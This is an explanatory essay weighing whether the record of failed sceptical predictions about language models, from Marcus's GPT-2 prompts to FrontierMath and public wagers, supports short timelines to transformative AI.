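# Whether the track record of AI capability claims favours short timelines to transformative AI over sceptics' predictions

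## The argument from failed predictions, and the terms needed to judge it

The argument from failed predictions is about how soon very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. Since about 2019, critics have often claimed that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could not do some task or would not do it for many years. Later models did many of those tasks. Defenders of the argument conclude that the critics deserve less trust, and that AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution is probably closer than the critics think.

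A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train a large network of adjustable numbers on an enormous quantity of writing by having it repeatedly guess the next word or part of a word. After each guess, the training procedure changes the numbers slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. The model answers a question by continuing the text, and developers improve its answers with further training, for instance on people's ratings of them. Much of the dispute is about whether such a program can learn to reason or can only imitate the reasoning in its training text. A common yardstick is the GPT series from the American company OpenAI. The series began in 2018 and had reached GPT-2 by 2019 and GPT-6 by 2026.

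The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (autumn 2026) that at each stage of the GPT series, the psychologist Steven Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would get much better, and each time the next model was better. Alexander grants that progress will level off some day, but argues that nobody has a compelling reason to think it will stop at today's models or just below human ability. He made the argument more generally in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), writing that whenever people named something that AI could never do without "real understanding", AI went on to do it by better pattern-matching.

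This is an opponent's reading of Pinker. One of the lines Alexander quotes against him, from 2023, is "I doubt it will improve exponentially", which is compatible with considerable improvement. Still, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that Pinker has conceded he underestimated how capable language models would become.

Dylan Matthews, a former critic, reached a similar conclusion in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). As a journalist in 2015, he criticised effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, in an article because so many of them worried about an AI technology that did not yet exist. He now calls the article's dismissal of AI an obvious mistake, and he trusts the people he criticised "much, much more". He also works for a foundation that belongs to the movement. His beliefs have changed less than his tone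 suggests. He would once have dismissed outright a forecast that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, and he is now extremely sceptical of it.

Alexander argues that the doubters were wrong, and Matthews adds that a particular group of believers was right. Neither claim implies the other, since both camps could forecast badly. *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a 2024 Portside column, took roughly that view. After six years of hearing that language models would never manage some simple task, and then watching them do it, the columnist thought sceptics should be "more skeptical about their skepticism", but also called both sides wildly overconfident.

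### The four premises

Put in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Sceptics made definite claims about what AI could not do, or could not do for years.
2. Those claims failed at a high rate.
3. The failures reveal a systematic error in how sceptics judge AI. They are not a few misses that somebody picked out of a better record.
4. The same error affects the dates that sceptics give for the arrival of very powerful AI.

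If all four hold, anyone who has leaned on the sceptics' dates should move their own dates earlier.

People often disagree about whether a claim was definite. In 2022 Alexander bet that AI would master "image compositionality", roughly the ability to put the right parts together in the right way, and the test was five picture descriptions. An image generator passed in 2025. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that Alexander had won on the specifics but denied that the result settled the decades-old problem of compositionality. Alexander himself printed a harder description that the winning system got wrong. So a definite claim about five pictures failed, but a vaguer claim about an ability is at least still open to argument.

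The second and third premises need a count, but the defenders' evidence is mostly recollection. The 2024 columnist described bookmarking confident claims that language models could not do some complex reasoning task, and finding "reasonably often" that the best current model could already do it. The observation is real, but bookmarking confident claims selects the boldest ones, and the columnist gave no rate.

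The fourth premise is the largest step in the argument. A critic who holds that language models cannot reason is committed to a late date for powerful AI only if whatever must replace them is decades away. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) disputes that assumption. It lists landmark discoveries that led to current models, with entries for 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, and at that rate one more discovery of the same size would not take decades. This is a good reply to the critic, but it also weakens the argument from failed predictions. If needing a new kind of system would delay powerful AI by only a few years, then discovering that no new kind is needed brings the date forward by only a few years too.

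### Transformative AI, AGI and timelines

The phrase "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Roughly, he wrote, it is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a technology can satisfy in any of three ways:

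- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- They could perform, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of the transition.

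Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. The detailed definition's item about jobs describes what systems can do, whereas the rough definition requires the world to have changed. A laboratory could own a system that meets the detailed definition for years before it led to a change comparable to the one brought by the steam engine. Under the rough definition, which is the usual meaning of the phrase, transformative AI would arrive only when that change happened.

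Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the rough definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds like the common talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *How Big a Deal Was the Industrial Revolution* concedes that most people use "transformative" for much smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions and found them all somewhat ambiguous, because it is unclear what would count as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power.

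Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the more inclusive term, because a system that only sped up science enormously could transform the world without being general. Definitions of AGI vary a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND that language models mostly drafted and the named researchers checked, describes related concepts ranging from systems that do most economically valuable work at human level to systems that match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists. He meant an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the chance that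 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, 2026).

A timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gives one for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs: a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Shortening a timeline means moving probability from later dates to earlier ones, and the argument does not require certainty. Alexander defends the argument but still gives a 25% chance that such AI will arrive after 2045 or never.

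"Short timelines" is the view that transformative AI is likely within about ten years, which from 2026 means by about 2036. In 2016, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Alexander's median of 2034 is a short timeline for AGI, but it is less clear whether he holds a short timeline for transformative AI. He adds a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them, and he gives only even odds that this gap will last less than ten years.

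### Limit claims, date claims and effect claims

Predictions about AI can be sorted into three kinds, which events settle in different ways. A hypothetical critic in 2021 might have made one of each about court interpreters. "A language model cannot interpret a witness's testimony accurately" is a limit claim, because it denies that a kind of system can do a task and gives no date. "No AI system will pass the court interpreters' examination before 2030" is a date claim. "In 2035 the courts will employ as many interpreters as they do now" is an effect claim, because it concerns jobs rather than what a system can do in a test.

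Suppose that in 2027 a language model interprets testimony accurately and passes the examination, but the law still requires a sworn human who is accountable for mistakes, so the courts keep their interpreters past 2035. The critic would have been wrong about the limit and the date but right about the effect. Someone who had used those two errors to predict mass unemployment among interpreters would have predicted the effect less accurately than the critic did.

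Sarma and colleagues make a related distinction between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and when society begins to change measurably. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be correct.

The kinds of claim also differ in how they can be scored. Events can prove an undated limit claim false but never true, because a better system might always appear later. Every such claim that events have settled has therefore failed, so a 100% failure rate among them would tell us nothing about the judgment of the people who made them. The surviving claims do carry information, but they remain unsettled. Date claims are better suited to scoring because each is right or wrong once its deadline passes. Effect claims can also have deadlines, but people often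 disagree about how much of a change in jobs or output to attribute to AI.

Many limit claims fail when an AI system does well on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems. Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a broad multiple-choice examination, is typical. GPT-3 answered about 44% of its questions correctly in 2020, Sarma and colleagues report, and by 2024 several models scored above 86%, close to the level of human experts. A score that high refutes the claim that no language model could pass the examination, but it does not show whether the model could do the job for which a person would sit such an examination.

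### Who counts as a sceptic

People in these debates use "sceptic" for at least three positions, and a person can hold one without the others.

Some sceptics doubt that language models lead to general intelligence. Marcus, a prominent example, called the models "deeply flawed imitators" in a lecture in October 2025. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), some researchers in this camp blame the structure of the models and others blame the way developers train them, but all are convinced that human minds have some basic ingredient that training on text cannot recreate. People who doubt language models do not necessarily think that general intelligence is far off. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks that models of the current type cannot reach human-level intelligence, said in 2024 that getting there would take "several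 years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer.

A pace sceptic can accept that current methods may lead to AGI but expect them to take longer than enthusiasts say. Alexander gives several reasons for this view when he sets out his own timeline. Computing power may run short around 2028, training data are scarcer at the top of the human range than at the bottom, and a model that cannot keep learning as it works may do a job poorly. He calls the research group Epoch AI the smartest people he knows of with late timelines. Pace sceptics make date claims, so their record bears most directly on the fourth premise.

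Sceptics about AI's economic effect may hold almost any view of the technology itself. The group that Sarma and colleagues call "economic skeptics" expects transformation in the 2040s or later, because regulation, robotics and the reorganisation of firms all take time. The writer Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that AI has repeatedly done things that people said it would never do. He finds the absence of rapid growth and mass job losses more puzzling because of this record. Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (2026), refuses to take extreme claims about AI's consequences seriously until someone shows him those consequences, and he offers a bet about the next three years. A list of tasks that language models have mastered since 2019 is not evidence against either position.

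The best-known failed predictions are limit claims, which say what AI systems cannot do, and they count mainly against sceptics who doubted the technical route. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so a defender of the argument has to show that sceptics about pace and effect have been making the same mistake. Showing that other people called sceptics were wrong is not enough.

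### How evidence changes the odds

How far should a run of failed predictions move anyone? There is a standard rule for this, which probability theorists call Bayes' rule. Take two rival hypotheses, for instance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years and that it will not. Write the initial belief as odds: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Then work out the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule is a multiplication:

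new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this many sceptical claims had a 90% chance of failing if transformative AI is near, and a 60% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Prior odds of 1 to 4 that transformative AI is near then become 1.5 to 4, and the probability rises from 20% to about 27%. If the second figure were 10%, the ratio would be 9, the odds would become 9 to 4 and the probability would rise to about 69%.

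We can apply the rule again to each new piece of evidence, but only if it doesn't repeat earlier evidence. If a single new model overturns ten limit claims in a month, multiplying ten times would count much the same event ten times.

The two versions of the example have the same failures and differ only in the estimate of how often sceptics would have been wrong even if transformative AI were still far off. That estimate is easy to leave out, because a string of embarrassing quotations feels like strong evidence by itself. Economic sceptics would put the estimate high, because they expect models to keep passing examinations while the economy changes slowly. For them, failed limit claims are nearly as probable on one hypothesis as on the other, so the ratio is close to 1.

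## Sceptics' claims about single tasks, and what happened to them

### Marcus's prompts to GPT-2 and GPT-3

Several of the best-known sceptical claims about language models began as lists of mistakes. In January 2020 Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. He had given GPT-2 the openings of short texts to continue. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each, and five trophies after one was added to a table with two. It also wrote that a person from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. On a small test set that Marcus had presented the month before, it scored about 20.6%.

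Marcus concluded that GPT-2 "has no idea what it is talking about". He set no deadline and was describing GPT-2, so later models cannot make the claim false. He also treated GPT-2, which starts with almost no built-in knowledge of grammar, objects or causes, as an experiment on whether learning from data alone could produce understanding. He wrote that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches, but later models cast doubt on that advice.

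GPT-3 came out a few months later. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (August 2020), wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit", and they printed six failures:

- Someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, drinks it and dies.
- A host whose dining table is too wide for the doorway saws the door in half.
- A lawyer with stained trousers goes to court in a bathing suit.
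- To a question about where the clothes are that someone left at the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 replied: "I have a lot of clothes."
- A story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette wanders off to the Cremation Association of North America.
- Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top, because he already has one. The sensible ending is that Jack will make Janet take it back, but GPT-3 wrote "He will get a top."

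The last example came from a 1972 doctoral thesis, and Marcus and Davis observed that language technology still could not handle it nearly fifty years later. They concluded that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence", and again gave no deadline.

In 2022 Scott Alexander tested a newer version of GPT-3 on both lists. He reported the results in *My Bet*, the post that announced his wager with a reader called Vitor on image compositionality. Of the nine GPT-2 failures, the newer model got five right and two wrong, and two were arguable, so he scored it between five and seven. He scored it 4.5 out of six on the GPT-3 failures, with four right and half a mark for the lawyer example, in which the model's lawyer now knew that a bathing suit was wrong but hoped the court might be lenient. He gave no marks for the example about Jack's top, which the model ended with "He will like a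 bottom." Alexander's summary, that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two", is stronger than these scores support.

Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the wording of the prompts. When one prompt described someone leaving their keys in a pub and going home, the model's continuation put the keys in a purse. When he instead asked a plain question about where the keys were, it put them on the table in the bar. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar trick. GPT-3 handled Marcus's GPT-2 examples well after the writer told it that it was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly.

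Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. They reported that GPT-3 judged the grape juice safe once the story became a multiple-choice question, but objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That objection is serious for anyone who has to rely on the system. It is weaker as evidence that the model lacked the knowledge altogether, although one right answer to a two-option question proves little either way.

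Davis and Marcus also reran their whole collection. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (June 2022), they pointed out that Alexander had retested only past failures, so he could have detected improvement but not deterioration. In 2020 they had counted 45% successes in 157 tests. In 80 tests of the newer model they counted 50%, and clear failures fell from 45% to 40%. Some answers had got worse, such as the number of frogs on a log after two of six leave and three more join. The old model gave the correct answer, seven, and the new one gave five. They graded severely, failing an otherwise good answer about a diner with soup and no spoon because it suggested asking for a fork. They granted that bizarre answers had become much rarer.

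### Meaning, pushed tables and trick questions

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more ambitious claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (July 2020), that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They used "form" to mean the text itself and "meaning" to mean the link between a text and what its author wants to convey about the world outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. When an islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

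Bender and Koller's claim has no deadline, and because it is a priori, they meant it to hold whatever a model's output looked like. But their appendices included tests of GPT-2, which gave useless advice about the bear and could not reliably finish "Three plus five equals". The arithmetic example was out of date almost at once. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which OpenAI released in May 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 got two-digit additions right 100% of the time when the prompt included worked examples. A defender of Bender and Koller can still say that a model gives correct sums or sound advice without meaning anything by them, but then the claim can't be used to predict what such a model will be unable to do.

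In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, anyone can see that the object will move too. He thought that a model trained on text would never learn this, even a "GPT-5000", because "there's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 handled such questions with ease a year after the interview.

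GPT-4 was also trained on images, so it is not a clean test of a claim about text. But the GPT-3 model that Davis and Marcus tested in 2022 was trained only on text, and even under their strict grading it correctly answered that a cookie disintegrates in lemonade and that you have to move a sack of potatoes to get at the flour underneath. LeCun may have been right that nobody writes down what happens to an object on a pushed table, but he was wrong to infer that a model could not learn it from what people do write.

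In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published in The Economist some questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. The model gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and October 2016 as the date when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", by which he meant that the model had no idea that it had no idea, but he did not say how long he expected this to remain true.

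GPT-3's failure to recognise nonsense questions also depended partly on the prompt. A LessWrong user claimed that it could often tell sense from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that the model was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would dismiss a meaningful question if it was odd enough. Later chat models reject absurd premises much more often, though they can still accept subtler false ones.

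Hofstadter changed his mind. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said that seeing his core beliefs collapse was traumatic and that he feared AI would soon eclipse human beings. But in *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI*, an article in The Atlantic that July, he complained about the hollow prose GPT-4 had produced in imitation of his own.

### Tao and FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best models solved under 2% of them. Epoch had asked the mathematician Terence Tao for his opinion, and he expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". "Several" is vague, but Tao's prediction is closer to giving a date than anything from Marcus, LeCun or Hofstadter.

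Epoch added a harder set, Tier 4, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

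The corrections explain little of the rise in scores. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would still have scored about 58%. Tier 4 did not exist when Tao spoke, and models had saturated it 22 months later, so he was wrong on any ordinary reading of "several years".

Tao also underestimated the speed of progress on a benchmark, though he is not a sceptic in Marcus's sense. He has experimented with AI tools in his own work and written hopefully about them. His mistake may therefore be common among people who know how hard a task is for humans, whether or not they are sceptical of language models.

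### A sceptical forecast written in advance

Thane Ruthenis made a set of sceptical predictions in *A Bear Case*, a LessWrong post from March 2025. He thinks AGI would probably kill everyone within a year, so he has no wish to play the subject down. He expected that none of the known ways of improving language models would lead to AGI. Readers who gave a figure for their agreement with his rough picture put it between about 60% and 80%.

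| Prediction in March 2025 | Position in October 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath will probably fall by the end of 2025, but may last for years | Best scores on the original problems were around 40% in December 2025; Tier 4 fell in September 2026 | Wrong: he expected faster progress |
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | GPT-5 completed far longer tasks than GPT-4 | Probably wrong |
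| Much longer chains of reasoning will not lead to mathematics being "solved" | Models have exhausted the hardest tier of one benchmark; he set no test for "solved" | Open, but weaker than in 2025 |
| Training by trial and reward will not carry over to fields where answers are hard to check | He set no test | Open |
| In the 2030s language models will be useful tools, without having become AGI | Not yet due | Open |

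The grade for GPT-5 needs some defence. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and a later correction lowered recent values by at most 20%. Ruthenis thought GPT-4.5 was not much better than GPT-4, and if so, most of that gain came after GPT-4.5. He could reply that he had predicted "meaningless benchmark jumps" from new models, and that he thought METR's tasks were unrealistically tidy. These may be good points about benchmarks, but they would also let him dismiss most of the evidence against his forecast that could arrive before the 2030s.

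Ruthenis acknowledged that if mathematics were solved, the rest of his predictions might fail. He guessed that somebody would find the missing approach in five to fifteen years, or roughly between 2030 and 2040. Like LeCun, he doubts language models but does not place AGI many decades away.

### Did the answers leak into the training data?

Once a critic publishes a prompt, the next model may be trained on it, and perhaps on the right answer too. A pass would then show only that the model had been trained on the test. To check for this, Alexander tried a conceptually similar prompt of his own alongside each of Marcus's GPT-2 prompts. He found no sign that OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, but he did not publish his own prompts or a score for them, so readers cannot check this finding.

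The critics' own rerun is better evidence on whether leaked answers drove the improvement. Davis and Marcus had put their whole collection online in August 2020, with comments explaining what was wrong with each bad answer. OpenAI said the newer model's training data ended in June 2021, so the model could have learned the answers. If leaked answers were driving the improvement, the success rate on that collection should have risen sharply, but it rose by only five percentage points. The newer model even failed the story of Jack's top, although the magazine article had printed the intended ending.

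Leakage is also unlikely to explain the pushed-table result. According to OpenAI, the vast majority of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, four months before LeCun gave his example. Leakage is a greater concern for FrontierMath. Its problems are unpublished, which keeps them out of ordinary training text, but OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and received many of the problems and solutions. Epoch held some back, so scores on those problems are better evidence, though it would be odd if leakage alone had raised a model's score from 5% to nearly 100%.

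### Does fixing an example remove the defect?

The other sceptical reply is that the examples were only symptoms. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that Alexander's argument was true as far as it went, but saw no reason to think that newer models had overcome "the underlying problem — a lack of cognitive models of the world". *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander's 2022 follow-up post, quotes this reply at length. Marcus told Communications of the ACM that the defect came from what researchers now call distribution shift, or trouble with cases that differ from the training examples, and that he had pointed it out in 1998. Steven Pinker went further in *Will future deep learning models …*. He doubted that larger models would stop blundering, and added that even if they did, this would not show that they were approaching AGI.

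Alexander concedes that Marcus could be right about the defect even if all his examples had been fixed. In *My Bet* he imagines somebody criticising ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked mostly by matching keywords, because it starts over when a user says "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation. A year later its makers release ELIZA 2.0, which keeps track of the conversation and asks why the user is saying hello now. The complaint no longer applies, but ELIZA 2.0 still has nothing like human intelligence.

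In 1979, as Alexander recalls, Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster could also decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. Deep Blue later beat the world champion but could not play checkers. Hofstadter was wrong because chess needed less general intelligence than he had thought. When a claim that "only real intelligence could do this" fails, we may therefore learn more about the task than about the machine.

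It is hard to find an observation that would count against the claim of a hidden defect. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed, so the result could not have shown whose view was right. Such mistakes also don't prove that a mind has no model of the world. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but few people would say that five-year-olds have no model of the world.

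The range of the improvements is more informative. ELIZA's makers could have fixed individual complaints by hand, but between GPT-2 and the 2022 version of GPT-3, more training and more data improved counting, geography and advice about acid together. By 2026 the same line of systems was solving unpublished research-level mathematics, which was not on any sceptic's list. The models may still have a defect compatible with this progress, and it may explain why they are unreliable, which was largely Marcus's original complaint. But it has been a poor predictor of which tasks models would fail to master.

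Alexander was not certain of his own side either. In the follow-up post, he gave a 66% chance that by 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for instance by beating a ten-year-old at it. He gave only a 40% chance that AGI would need no further paradigm change, apart from extras such as sensors and a longer memory for text.

### How both sides chose their examples

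Marcus and Davis openly looked for failures. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, the full record of their 2020 tests, they explain that they first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the prompts that it answered reasonably and kept no record of them. For this and other reasons they called their totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged anyone from using the collection to measure progress. They nevertheless used it that way two years later, so the small rise from 45% to 50% is weak evidence. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, likewise described a further batch as somewhat cherry-picked for failure, and left out about ten correct answers to one kind of story.

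The same record also weakens the evidence from Alexander's retest. Marcus and Davis ran nearly every prompt at two settings, one of which added some randomness to the model's choice of words. The original GPT-3 finished the lemonade story sensibly at one setting, with the cigarette butt stuck in the glass. At the other, it finished the dining table story sensibly, with the host taking the table apart to get it through the doorway. For each story, the magazine article printed the worse answer from the other setting, with the cremation association and the sawn door. So two of the four answers that Alexander counted as plainly right in 2022 were to prompts that the old model could already get right. When a system's answers vary between attempts, some failures are due to chance, so retesting only the failures will show an improvement even if the system has not changed.

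Retelling can also make a claim stronger. In *Open Thread 228*, Alexander reports Marcus's complaint that he had offered GPT's performance as evidence against its paradigm, but Alexander had described it as a proof. The difference affects how to score Marcus's record, because someone can offer misleading evidence without making a false prediction.

These cases also can't give a failure rate for sceptical claims. Nobody kept a list of the claims as people made them, and people repeat the ones that failed because the ones that still hold make dull anecdotes. Marcus, Bender and Koller, LeCun and Hofstadter gave no dates, so only Tao's "several years" and Ruthenis's end of 2025 could turn out too early or too late. Both predictions were wrong, because Tao expected too little of AI and Ruthenis expected too much.

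## Wagers, and audits of whole records

People tend to remember examples that favour their own side. A wager avoids some of this bias because both sides agree on the question and the deadline before either knows the answer. An audit reduces it in another way, by counting both the correct and the failed predictions that a person published over some period. Neither method can show how sceptics in general have performed, because someone still has to choose whose claims to test and which of them to count.

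### Alexander and Vitor on image generation

Scott Alexander's wager with Vitor, a reader of his blog, began with DALL-E 2, an image generator OpenAI released in 2022. It could draw most of the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to fix most such problems. Vitor thought they showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving them was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general intelligence.

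The loser would pay $100. The terms listed five descriptions, including one for an oil painting in which a factory is the setting and a man looks at a cat in a top hat. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator, which Alexander could choose, would make ten pictures of each. Alexander would win if at least three of the five descriptions each produced a picture that was right in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

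These are unusually precise terms, but people still disagreed about whether a model had met them.

| Date | Image generator | Descriptions drawn correctly, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to outside graders |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to the same graders |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to a LessWrong user |
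| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 according to Alexander |

The dispute began when Alexander (2022), in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, declared victory based on pictures from Imagen. He called them "some evidence that simple scaling and normal progress are enough". Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his labellers look at the pictures. They accepted only the cat, because the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the basketball, which was meant to be red, was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline. A reader who defended him in the comments on Marcus's blog still conceded that the bar "was set very low".

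The graders' strictness still mattered. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, the LessWrong post that gave the score of four, raised the concern that Chen might again find the basketball not red enough. When Gwern agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won, he too had to judge the ball's colour, and he counted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

Vitor clearly lost in the end. Alexander reports that ChatGPT 4o got all five descriptions right on the first try, which counts against Vitor's view that the problem needed something close to general intelligence. But if the outside graders were right, Alexander's original forecast that a few months of research would fix the problem was also wrong. After 19 months, the best model they tested could still draw only two of the five scenes. The three-year deadline let Alexander win despite being much too optimistic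 about the speed of progress.

### Barnett's change of sides

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has bet both for and against rapid AI progress. In 2022, he and Besiroglu challenged a recent post whose writer put the chance of AI reaching "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years at more than 30%. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one item on a list of AI advances would happen by the start of 2026, and two people accepted.

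In November 2022 Barnett said he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the deadline.

Barnett also shortened his timeline, moving his median to 2047 and his single most likely year to 2035. The argument from failed predictions supports this kind of update, but a median of 2047 is still not a short timeline. One reader told him that he should cut it further because he had lost the bet so early.

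Slow progress on the wager's list would have been strong evidence against the claim that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Believers in that claim expected fast progress, but someone who put transformative AI in the 2040s could have expected it too. Barnett's loss therefore removed an argument against short timelines but did not prove them right.

In January 2023, just after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterm exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Barnett at even odds that no AI would earn As on five out of six of his exams by the end of January 2029. Caplan would do the marking. Two months later he gave GPT-4 the midterm and it earned an A. That did not settle the bet, but models had almost six years left to earn the other As, and probably nobody would take Caplan's side at even odds today.

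GPT-4 thus hurt the sceptics' position in two wagers in the same month, but the two results are largely one piece of evidence because they concern the same model.

### Marcus and Brundage on the end of 2027

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a wager at odds of ten to one. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was optimistic about AI progress. The two men took the criteria from two of Marcus's own essays, which therefore reflect his view of what AI cannot do. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing legal briefs without inventing cases and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

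Three of the ten tasks are much harder than these: writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Brundage needs AI to complete at least one of them, because the other seven tasks would not be enough for him to win. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, thought everyone would agree that AI had not yet managed any of the three, and the wager remains open.

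A win for Marcus would be weak evidence about most timelines, because someone who expects AGI in 2032 has no reason to expect a machine to write a prizewinning novel in 2027 and could bet on Marcus's side. A win for Brundage would be much more informative, provided the two men could agree that he had won. Graders have argued for months about the colour of a basketball, and they will probably find it harder to agree on whether a book is of "Pulitzer calibre".

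Wagers are also a selected sample, because they exist only where two people disagree and can find terms both accept. *Gary Marcus*, an archive of Alexander's posts, describes an earlier offer from Marcus to Elon Musk, who had suggested that AGI might arrive before 2029. Marcus named five things he thought AI could not do by then, and Musk had not responded when Alexander wrote about it. Neither that offer nor the one about GPT-4's mistakes, which Alexander declined, produced a result. Vitor, who did lose, was a blog commenter, so his loss is weak evidence about professional researchers who doubt language models.

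### An audit of Marcus

An audit can cover the claims that nobody bet on. David Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (March 2026) covers the 474 posts that Marcus had published on his blog since May 2022. Goldblatt used language models to extract 2,218 testable claims and score each against the evidence available on 2 March. Where the evidence allowed a verdict, Marcus was right more often than wrong. He did best on claims about specific technical defects, such as security weaknesses, and badly on predictions that the AI boom would collapse.

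Goldblatt gave figures for two groups of claims in a discussion of the work on the programmers' forum Hacker News, which the site frontpage reproduces. Of 120 claims about hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models invent, 57% came out as supported. Of 63 claims about a financial bubble, 41% came out as contradicted. The second figure is worse for Marcus, but it means that evidence had not contradicted most of his bubble claims. Many such claims have no deadline, so a later crash could still support them.

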